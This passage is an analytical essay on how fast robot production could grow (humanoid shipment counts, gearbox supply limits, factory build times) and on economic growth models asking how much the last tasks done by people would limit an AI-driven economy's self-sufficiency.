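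Control by a frontier model is also still expensive. On the hardest tasks in a real-robot benchmark, Playground found that the leading language model succeeded one time in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. That comes to $230 an hour, compared with the $10 or less that Todd allowed for running a humanoid's AI. Most of the cost comes from failed attempts, so if the model succeeded nine times in ten, a completed task would cost about $12 and take about three minutes. Playground expects the model to reach that success rate within a year if the pace of progress since September continues, but to succeed only about one time in four if progress returns to the slower pace of the past two years.

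Even at $12 for three minutes' work, using the model would cost $240 an hour. The programs that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote avoid this expense because the arms can run them repeatedly without the model. That suits repetitive work, but a robot would have to stop and call the model again if it encountered something its program didn't cover.

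## How many robots exist, what they do and how fast output could grow

Better software can improve only the robots that exist. Factories around the world had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and installed more than 600,000 that year. The federation, an industry body, expects installations to reach 806,000 a year by 2029. Humanoid output is growing much faster, but there are still only tens of thousands of humanoids.

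### Counting humanoids

Counts of humanoids for 2025 range from 7,000 to 18,000. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports the federation's first published figure. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, gives its own count in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), and Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) gives an estimate made for Epoch AI. Fortune (2026) and CGTN (2026) report figures from two other research firms, Omdia and IDC.

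| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | Full-size humanoids sold for commercial and professional use | About 7,000 |
| Omdia | Humanoids shipped | Over 13,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Humanoids installed | About 16,000 |
| Epoch AI | Humanoids produced | About 16,000 |
| IDC | Humanoids shipped | About 18,000 |

The federation counted only robots taller than 140 centimeters whose makers intend them for work other than research and entertainment. The height cutoff probably explains most of the gap between its count and Counterpoint's total of 16,000. AGIBOT, the largest maker, shipped about 5,200 humanoids in 2025, and only 1,300 of them were full-size. Unitree, the second largest, had 27% of Counterpoint's total, or about 4,300 robots, and its main product is the small G1. Subtracting AGIBOT's 3,900 small robots and all of Unitree's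 from Counterpoint's total leaves about 7,800. This only roughly matches the federation's figure, since Unitree also sells full-size humanoids and other companies sell small ones. The federation's figure may also be a little low, because the federation covered a sample of suppliers and did not adjust for the rest.

Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) adds that the federation counts a robot as humanoid if it looks like a person and works autonomously in places designed for people, even if it has no legs. Some of the 7,000 robots sold may therefore be mobile manipulators with a humanlike upper body, so rising sales of "humanoids" don't necessarily mean buyers want legs.

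Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter. The nine-month total is over 38,000, and as many shipped in the third quarter alone as in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, annual shipments will have grown about 3.4 times, doubling roughly every seven months.

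Other counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Shipments are clearly rising, but the total could be off by half.

According to Counterpoint's figures, makers shipped about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026. IDC's growth rate implies that they shipped about 3,000 more in 2024. Even if all of them still work, there is only about one humanoid for every 90 factory robots. A breakthrough in control software would therefore reach far more factory arms than humanoids, although many of those arms are caged, lack cameras and would need new equipment to use it.

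### What buyers use them for

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, research and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint Research. Another 19% went to service and guidance, for example in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses and logistics took 5%, about 4,000 robots between them.

Fewer than 4,000 humanoid robots are probably doing a worker's job. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, and that carmakers' trials involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants." The federation also says most current uses are specialized and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Nobody has published a count of humanoids that work full shifts without help.

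Customers have confirmed a few sites, including those at BMW and the battery maker CATL. Counterpoint Research reports that groups of AGIBOT's G2 robots work on production lines at the consumer electronics maker Longcheer and the car parts maker Joyson Electronics. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, raised its 2026 target for its Walker S robots to 5,000, from between 2,000 and 3,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so to meet the target it would have to ship about four times as many in the second half.

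Lee would take a boom in humanoids as a sign that full automation is on its way. A boom has begun, but so far it is weak evidence that robots are replacing workers, because most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that deal with people in parks, shops and other public places. In January Counterpoint Research predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new humanoids in 2027. Their share in the first half of 2026 was about 18%, so it would have to quadruple for the prediction to come true. If it does, the number of humanoids will be much better evidence of whether AI still needs people.

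Specialized machines currently do far more of this work. The release in LiveNews.co.nz reports sales of 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, nearly 17 times the federation's count of humanoids. Surgical robots, at 8,400, also outsold full-size humanoids. People still greatly outnumber robots of every kind. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, or one for about every 66 employees. In South Korea, the most automated country, the ratio is one to nine.

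### Growth by kind of robot

Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They began with output in 2025 and the trend since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
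| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, which would be of no use in a chip factory.

If these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider that very speculative, because doubling is easy when starting from a few hundred robots and because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the quadruped trend more. Buyers use quadrupeds for inspection and security, and Chinese makers have cut prices to as little as $1,600, over 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics.

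They looked at wars to estimate how a surge in demand could affect output. The table shows how many times larger output became each year before and after demand jumped. The last column is the figure after the jump divided by the figure before it.

| Product | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
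| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière treat speedups of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most relevant, which matches the speedups for planes and tanks. They imagine a surge beginning at the end of 2027, when makers would be producing 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. That doubling rate multiplies output by about 2.5 a year. A speedup of 1.4 raises the yearly multiple to 3.5, and a speedup of 2.2 raises it to 5.5. After three years at those rates, output would reach between 9 million and 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

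The starting point looks realistic. Makers shipped humanoids at a rate of 64,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026. If that rate doubled every nine months, it would reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

The wartime comparison could overstate how fast robot output would grow, because governments could order car companies to build tanks and ordinary buyers have no such power. But growth could also be faster than in wartime, since a machine that replaced most manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did. Such a surge in investment would also increase output of industrial arms. Denain and Rivière think output of established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. If factories were installing 700,000 arms a year at the end of 2027, they could be installing 3 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030, provided there were enough parts.

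### Factories and the people in them

A surge in demand wouldn't raise output much until companies had built new factories. Building one in China can take six to nine months, although 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In Western countries, it usually takes more than two years. Converting an existing car plant is faster. Ford, for example, switched its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

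Denain and Rivière base their estimate of floor space on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' humanoid plant, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it could make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to a car factory's 0.1 cars per square foot a year. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equal to some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people would be needed to build the plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

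RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate relies heavily on a target the plant has not come near. At 500 robots per 70,000 square feet, 10 million humanoids would need 1.4 billion square feet. That figure is too pessimistic, because a plant with few orders leaves much of its floor idle, but it shows how little evidence there is about mass production of humanoids. The similarity to car factories probably supports the estimate better.

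### Why gearboxes set the ceiling

Most of a humanoid's parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are at least as plentiful relative to demand. But there are only enough torque sensors, which measure turning force, and precise position sensors for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million.

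Reducers would run out first. A humanoid needs one at each major joint, and Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 per robot, depending on the design. There are three main types. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry a lot of weight, such as the thighs, and cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers. The most robots that makers could build is the world's output of each type divided by the number in each robot, and the scarcest type sets the limit. For cycloidal reducers, that is

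2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Planetary reducers give the same limit, since manufacturers make 3 million a year and each robot uses six. The table applies the calculation to other designs. The first two rows follow from Denain and Rivière's figures, and the other three are illustrative.

| Design | Planetary | Cycloidal | Strain wave | Most robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic humanoid | 6 | 4 | 12 | 500,000 |
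| Quadruped | 4 | 0 | 8 | 750,000 |
| Wheeled robot with two arms, half as many of each type | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| Humanoid with 44 more reducers in its hands | 6 | 4 | 56 | 214,000 |
| Humanoid with 100 more reducers in its hands | 6 | 4 | 112 | 107,000 |

The basic humanoid has fairly crude hands. Denain and Rivière say the latest version of Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and that reducer demand per robot could triple or more if other companies copied it. The fourth row shows the effect of tripling it. If every actuator needed a reducer, as in the last row, output would be capped at about twice what the industry is likely to ship in 2026. The real limit might be even lower, because existing suppliers may not have the capacity to make reducers small enough for fingers. But designers might find ways to move fingers with fewer gears.

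Simple grippers are therefore easier to mass-produce as well as more durable. Leaving out the legs could also help, but if all four cycloidal reducers were in the arms, a wheeled version would still hit the limit of 500,000 until its designers switched to another type of gear. A typical factory arm has six joints, so the 22 reducers in one basic humanoid could supply about three arms if the types matched. While reducers are scarce, building a humanoid makes sense only if it is worth more than the arms that companies could build instead.

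All these limits assume that humanoid makers get the entire supply of reducers. If other machines used half of the cycloidal reducers, the limit for basic humanoids would fall to 250,000, only about four times the rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026.

The limits will also rise. Making reducers requires accuracy to within micrometers but no clean rooms, and Chinese companies are investing heavily in it. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think that after a surge in demand, output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers are a serious obstacle to making millions of humanoids soon, but much less of one in the long run.

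### Output by the end of 2030

Allowing for factories and parts lowers the estimate for humanoids. If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of rapid growth. Denain and Rivière give these ranges for the annual production rate at the end of 2030.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
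| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drones can grow sooner because small workshops can make them. Ukraine's drone makers reached more than 2 million a year from such beginnings.

Forecasts that assume no sudden leap in ability are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and Bank of America predicts 1.2 million. The bank expected 90,000 in 2026. Reaching that total would require about 52,000 in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

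If 30 million people do the work that sustains AI, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, about 7 million robots could cover their hours. This assumes that the robots work at human speed and never break down or stop, so that each works more than four times a full-time employee's hours. Seven million robots is roughly a year's output at the plausible rate, so if robots could do the work, making enough of them would probably delay self-sufficiency by years rather than decades. But the calculation ignores how scattered the jobs are, which would leave many robots idle for much of the day.

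### A billion robots a year

Todd reached a far larger number in 2025. If robots could truly substitute for people in physical jobs, he thought output might reach a billion a year within five years through converted car factories. He based the estimate on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If half the capacity survived conversion, car factories could make

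(90 million × 1,500 / 80) × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year

which he rounds to a billion. It would use the whole car industry, leaving nobody to make cars.

Todd's calculation goes by weight and treats one car as equivalent to about nine robots. Denain and Rivière compared floor space instead, and found that a square foot of factory makes about as many humanoids as cars. On that basis, all the world's car factories would make around 80 million humanoids a year, about a tenth of Todd's figure. Neither measure is reliable, but weight seems the worse guide, because much of a car's weight is simple pressed metal, while much of the work in a robot goes into small, precise joints.

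The supply of parts also falls far short. A billion basic humanoids would need 4 billion cycloidal reducers, 2,000 times the current supply. Todd acknowledged that some input, such as a particular sensor, might become the bottleneck. A reader of his post argued that the flow of parts limits most factories and that robots with many precise joints would take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Twenty years seems too long given how fast output is growing, though most of today's robots are much simpler than the ones the reader had in mind.

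The two estimates are closer in time than they look, because Denain and Rivière stop three years after the surge, while Todd allows about five. If output reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept growing 5.5-fold each year, it would pass a billion in 2033. If it instead reached 5 million and grew 3.5-fold each year, it would pass a billion in 2035. Keeping up wartime growth for that long would be extraordinary, however, since every new round of factories needs far more parts than the last. Todd also gave a slower path in which car factories turn out to be unusable and output doubles every year from 10,000, taking 17 years to reach a billion.

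### What scale does to the price

Todd's price forecast uses a learning curve, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles. Solar power became about 20% cheaper with each doubling, and estimates for other industries run from 5% to 40%. If a humanoid costs $100,000 at the start and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then after n doublings it costs

$100,000 × 0.8ⁿ

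Ten doublings, or about a thousand times today's output, bring the cost to roughly $10,000. Todd notes that a humanoid uses about a tenth of the materials in a car, which might eventually cut the cost to $1,000. Todd then doubles that figure to allow for difficult precision parts. At $2,000 each, the hardware would cost about eight cents an hour over three years of continuous use.

The projected price depends heavily on the learning rate. After the same ten doublings, it would be about $60,000 at a rate of 5% and about $600 at a rate of 40%. A shortage of reducers could also keep prices up for a while, even if companies learned to assemble the rest of the robot cheaply.

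Humanoids already sell for much less than $100,000 on average. CGTN reports IDC figures for 2025 of $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots, or about $24,000 each. According to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, Smart Analytics Global expects about $1.6 billion in revenue from nearly 60,000 robots in 2026, or about $27,000 each. These averages include many small robots, so they don't show that Todd's starting price was wrong. For example, Noetix sells a humanoid called Bumi for under $1,600, and designed it to move well and interact with people rather than to work.

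If a full-size humanoid that could do a factory job sold for $25,000, its purchase price would come to about 95 cents an hour over three years of non-stop work, compared with $3.80 at Todd's starting price. Repairs and AI would then make up more of the hourly cost than the robot itself.

### Robots that build robots

Both estimates mostly leave out the possibility of robots helping to make more robots. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the factories, and expect robot labor to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots. Todd guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make growth 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in the past, but his five-year figure doesn't include that speedup. He also estimates the cost of each robot's AI but doesn't consider whether there would be enough chips to run a billion robots.

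Robots could take over the final assembly early. If 40,000 to 120,000 people can make 10 million humanoids a year, each person makes between 80 and 250, so a robot takes about 8 to 24 hours of factory labor. A humanoid as capable as a factory worker could therefore assemble another one in about a day. Makers might be producing 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, and a year's output at that rate would outnumber all the people needed to build and run the factories. Those robots could do the work if a software update made them capable enough.

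This might not speed up growth much at first, because assembly workers aren't scarce. Robots would help more if they could build factories around the clock or make the machine tools that cut reducers. Neither Todd nor Denain and Rivière estimate how much labor goes into the parts, or into the metals and machines used to make them.

Building and running factories that make 10 million robots a year would take at most 160,000 workers, so people could do the assembly for years without holding back economic growth. However, AI that still needed those workers would not be self-sufficient.

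## How much the last unautomated tasks hold back the rest

Tasks that still require people limit growth only once there are no more workers to move into them. Binder thinks that would take a long time. If people must still do one task in 20, workers replaced by machines in the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people. If Binder is right, a nearly complete set of specialized machines could allow enormous growth.

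Suppose 100 workers divide their time evenly among 20 tasks, five workers to a task, and every product needs all 20. Machines take over 19 of the tasks and can do any amount of them. The 95 freed workers join the five who do the last task, which now has 20 times as many people and can support 20 times the output. If people keep a share s of the work, output can therefore grow to at most

1/s

times its original level. The share s has to measure labor rather than the number of tasks. If the one remaining task had employed half the workforce, output could only double. By the same formula, people who kept the 1% to 5% of the work that Lee expects them to keep could support 20 to 100 times today's output.

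### When other work can partly make up for a missing task

The 1/s limit assumes strict complementarity, which means that more of one task is useless without more of all the others. A constant-elasticity production function relaxes this assumption:

Y = [Σ wᵢ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and wᵢ is that task's share of the work. Y and every yᵢ start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. No substitution is possible when σ is zero, and some is possible when σ is between zero and one, though every task remains essential.

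When σ is below one, the exponent on yᵢ is negative, so the terms for automated tasks shrink toward zero as machines do more and more of them. Only the tasks that people still do continue to limit output. If people do an amount y of each of those tasks, then

Y = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)) × y

Moving the whole workforce to these tasks makes y equal to 1/s, which gives

Y = (1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

This is 1/s again when σ is zero and 1/s² when σ is 0.5. If people keep 5% of the work, 1/s² is a 400-fold increase, which would take unlimited machines. The table shows the limits for smaller amounts of machine work.

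| Machine work on each automated task, relative to today | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 times | 20 | 62 | 83 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 72 | 290 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 72 | 400 |

The elasticity makes no difference until output has grown 20-fold. In Binder's model in *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, energy output takes 7.7 years after full automation to reach eight times its starting level. If it kept up the pace of its last doubling, it would reach 20 times its starting level nearly ten years after full automation. Binder expects people to have found ways to automate the final tasks by then.

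The middle column uses the σ that Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) chose in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They base it on studies of how easily machines can replace workers, which mostly estimate σ at between 0.3 and 0.7. The true σ should be lower, because those estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as would happen if cheap computing couldn't replace much other work.

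These values of σ are averages for large parts of the economy. In a single factory, σ is probably close to zero at first, because extra motors can't make up for a cable that nobody has connected. σ may rise over time as engineers redesign products to need fewer connections.

### Getting people to the work

Binder's figure also assumes that every freed worker can learn one of the remaining jobs and get to where it is. In the next table, only some of the freed workers move into those jobs. People keep 5% of the work, and machines are unlimited.

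| Freed workers who move | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.3 | Limit if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 10 | 58 |
| Half | 10.5 | 38 | 210 |
| All | 20 | 72 | 400 |

If tasks were strict complements and workers did not move between them, automating 95% of the work would add nothing to output. Jones (2026) similarly warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3, output would rise about 2.3-fold if workers stayed where they were, but 15-fold if they all moved to the three weak links.

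Moving office workers into physical jobs would matter even before there were good robots. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI could do unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, gross domestic product (GDP) would rise by only 18%. Their calculation leaves the freed office workers idle. If they all took physical jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%.

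Lee objects that the remaining tasks are scattered across mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces. A mine with five jobs that somebody has to cover around the clock would employ 22 people, because each job takes 4.4 people working 2,000 hours a year. If machines took over 95% of the work, the rest would add up to full-time work for about one person. But if that work could come up at any hour and couldn't wait, somebody would always have to be there, which would take 4.4 people. The mine would then have cut its labor by 80% rather than 95%, and its original staff could run five such mines rather than 20.

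Scattered work is therefore a bigger problem when growth means opening new sites. Expanding an existing mine is easier because the person on duty has time to spare. Repairs that can wait are also easier, since one technician can look after many telephone poles, although driving between them counts as labor. Lee's objection could plausibly reduce Binder's limit from 20-fold to about fivefold, which would still be a large expansion. Retraining office workers would raise the limit again.

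### Why weak-links models forecast slow growth

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that hold back output in this way "weak links." In their model, machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. Some of the economy's output pays for research, which improves machines faster than it improves people. Machines then take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. They calibrated the model to US history in two ways.

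| | Past patterns continue | Every industry becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above its earlier trend | Infinite, unless people must keep some tasks |

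Infinite income is impossible, so the last entry mostly shows that the model stops being useful before 2060 in the faster case. Jones's slides from May 2026 raise the projected growth in 2040 to 13% in that case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner.

The speed of automation also explains much of the gap between these forecasts and Binder's. At 1.7% a year, machines would need about 176 years to take over 95% of the tasks people do now, and at 4% they would need 75. The rate rises over time in the model, but Binder asks what would happen if AI became able to do nearly all the work within a short time. Jones and Tonetti's low forecasts are a reason to doubt that this will happen soon, but they are much weaker evidence that the last 5% of tasks would stop growth if it did.

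The choice of σ affects the forecasts less than it affects the limits in the tables. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and found that income in 2060 would be 19% above trend, not far from the 13% they later found with 0.3. They fit the rest of the model to the same history each time, so a change in σ leads to offsetting changes elsewhere in the model.

Their estimate of past automation matters more. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the important tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the measured advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Even a small error upward could matter. Whether growth keeps accelerating in their model depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

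Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually settles down if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. With σ at 0.3, the dividing line is an x of 1.75%, barely higher than the 1.7% in the slower case.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that research in the model improves machines across all tasks, while real companies would direct it at whatever was holding them back. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) partly supports this. In its model, machines improve as they gather data, and when tasks are complements, investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, so automation keeps spreading. Coey adds that machines may make people better at the remaining tasks. If AI guidance doubled what each worker could do, as Forethought guesses it might, all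 the limits on output with unlimited machines would also double.

### What slow physical automation would do

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) examines physical work using a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, AI can do any job given enough computing power, so labor's share of income eventually falls to zero. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as an hour of desk work. In Bara's numerical example, AI can do all the desk work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Between those two points, people earn about half of all income.

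These dates are illustrative. They assume that computing power grows by about 22% a year and that the economy has only 500,000 workers. If computing power doubled every year instead, the same equations would give about 3 and 27 years. Bara also treats physical automation as a matter of computing power alone and doesn't model how long it takes to build robots.

Bara's example is also a poor guide to bottlenecks because it sets σ at one. Output can then grow without limit as AI does more desk work, even if the amount of physical work never increases. Computing power growing at Bara's rate would raise output by about 10% a year while people did all the lifting and digging. Better designs and planning can save a lot of physical work, but an economy couldn't keep substituting them for physical work forever.

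*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* tests the effect of the last unautomated tasks more directly. It takes a 2023 growth model by Tom Davidson and permanently caps the share of tasks AI can do.

| Ceiling on automation | Peak growth a year | How long growth stays above 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% | Indefinitely |
| 95% | 71% | 47 years |
| 80% | 44% | 14 years |
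| 60% | 23% | 10 years |

The growth rates are very speculative. Automation in the model depends on how much computing power goes into training AI, so the model is a poor guide to how quickly factories could build robots. The comparison between rows is still informative. If 5% of tasks are never automated, peak growth is about a sixth lower and the boom eventually ends, but only after several decades.

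### Why self-sufficiency is different

A nearly complete set of specialized machines could therefore support a great deal of growth, but it would not make AI self-sufficient. If L is the number of workers relative to today, the limit with unlimited machines becomes

Y = L × (1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

If everyone died, human labor (L) would be zero, and so would output, whether people had been doing 5% of the work or a thousandth of 1%. Under strict complementarity, reducing their share from 5% to 1% raises the limit on growth fivefold, but it doesn't help AIs that have to survive alone.

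Growth rates in these models can be a poor guide to whether AI still needs people. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. In another version of the Davidson model, a tenth of tasks need up to a billion times more computing power to automate than the rest. Growth peaks at 60% a year, but full automation comes 15 years after growth first passes 10%, so AI would still depend on people throughout those years of fast growth.

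The formula is too strict in that it treats every task as essential. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, AIs on their own would need only the wiring.

Robots could get around some of the tasks they couldn't do. Suppose only people could do a repair that each machine needs about once in ten years. Without people, roughly a tenth of the machines would fail for good each year, but factories that could double the number of machines every year or two would easily replace them. The dangerous tasks are those with no substitute, such as fixing one of a handful of machines that make a part everything else needs.

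Businesses may have little reason to automate such tasks while people are available. If 100 people worldwide do an essential repair for $50,000 a year each, the total is only $5 million a year, and developing a special machine probably isn't worthwhile. If the economy grew 20-fold, the same repair could take 2,000 people and cost $100 million a year, and a machine might pay for itself. Growth gives businesses more reason to automate tasks that become expensive, but it can leave many cheap, essential ones to people. A repair that comes up once a year also produces very little data for training a robot.

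A general-purpose robot that is already on site could attempt the repair without anyone designing a machine for it. It could also learn unfamiliar jobs by experiment, as Cotra expects AIs to do, which would be much harder for a machine that can make only one kind of movement. Still, it might be difficult to tell when the last essential human job had been automated. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period when people still do a few tasks and nobody is sure how easily those people could be replaced.

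Scattered work would be less of a problem for robots than for people, because robots don't need shifts. The mine that needs 4.4 people to keep one on duty might need only one general-purpose robot and a spare. Such robots could be a small fraction of all machines and add little to growth, yet AI might not survive without them. Many could have wheels, but some would have to climb telephone poles, as in Lee's example.

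## What the choice of robot changes in growth forecasts

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoids that drop from the sky tomorrow, do any manual job as well as a person and build copies of themselves unaided. They call this scenario unrealistic but simple. Because each humanoid replaces a worker whose pay is known, they can work out what machine labor would cost and earn. Binder uses humanoids the same way in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which opens a 2026 series on how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder doubts that humanoids are the most efficient way to automate physical work. A delivery company, for example, would do better with self-driving vans than humanoid drivers. But a good enough humanoid could certainly replace a person, so pricing every manual job at the cost of a humanoid gives a cautious estimate of growth.

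### Payback and doubling

A robot's payback time is its price divided by the value of the work it does in a year.

| | Binder | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the robot | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| How it earns its keep | $30 an hour, every hour of the year | A $40,000 wage, times 3 for longer hours and 2 for higher productivity |
| Value of a year's work | About $260,000 | $240,000 |
| Payback time | 6 weeks | 5 months |

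Almost all of the difference comes from the price. Both calculations leave out repairs, electricity and the cost of running the AI. They also use today's wages, which robots would push down once there were enough of them to compete with each other. Even so, a robot that worked half the hours at half the speed would pay back Binder's price in about 24 weeks.

Even if robots earned back their price in six weeks and all the money went to buying more robots, their number could not double every six weeks, which would be a more than 400-fold increase in a year. The price of each robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory will go on making robots for perhaps ten years. Doubling the number of robots in one year would require building a second factory within that year, and the robots' work would have to pay for all of it.

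Forethought corrects for this by multiplying the factory's part of the price by the number of years over which owners normally spread its cost, divided by the doubling time. With a ten-year spread and a one-year doubling time, the factory part costs ten times as much. The note doesn't estimate how large that part is. If it is a share f of the price, the doubling time D, in years, has to satisfy

$240,000 × D = $100,000 × [(1 − f) + f × 10/D]

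| Share of the price that pays for factories and machines (f) | Doubling time (D) |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| All | 2.0 years |

So even a modest factory share more than doubles the five-month figure. Davidson and Hadshar add that new factories take one to two years to build, and that building them in weeks would be enormously expensive, if possible at all. They settle on one to two years, then reduce this to about a year or less because AI could do the mental work of making a robot. The reduction relies on a guess that this work makes up half the cost.

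Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a simpler estimate. In 2022 US manufacturers produced value equal to about 48% of their physical capital, so at that pace the capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years. Slow construction and the cost of labor would lengthen this, while running factories day and night and managing them better would shorten it. With these adjustments, they again arrive at about a year or less. The estimate counts food and clothing as if they could become machines, and it leaves out the mines, power plants and roads that factories depend on.

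Either figure would be a big change, since the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become easier to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every third doubling, nine doublings would take five and a quarter years instead of nine. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, as in fruit flies and rats, but they acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots and limit overall growth.

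### An economy that copies itself

Binder's model covers the whole supply chain. It combines input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other, with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. The model uses these data to estimate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy could grow if all output went back into production instead of being consumed.

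With only one industry, the calculation takes a single line. Say that each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and d dollars of replacement equipment, and requires the industry to own c dollars of equipment and buildings. Growing at a rate g means adding gc dollars of new capital for each dollar of output. If nothing is left over, then

1 = a + d + gc, so g = (1 − a − d)/c

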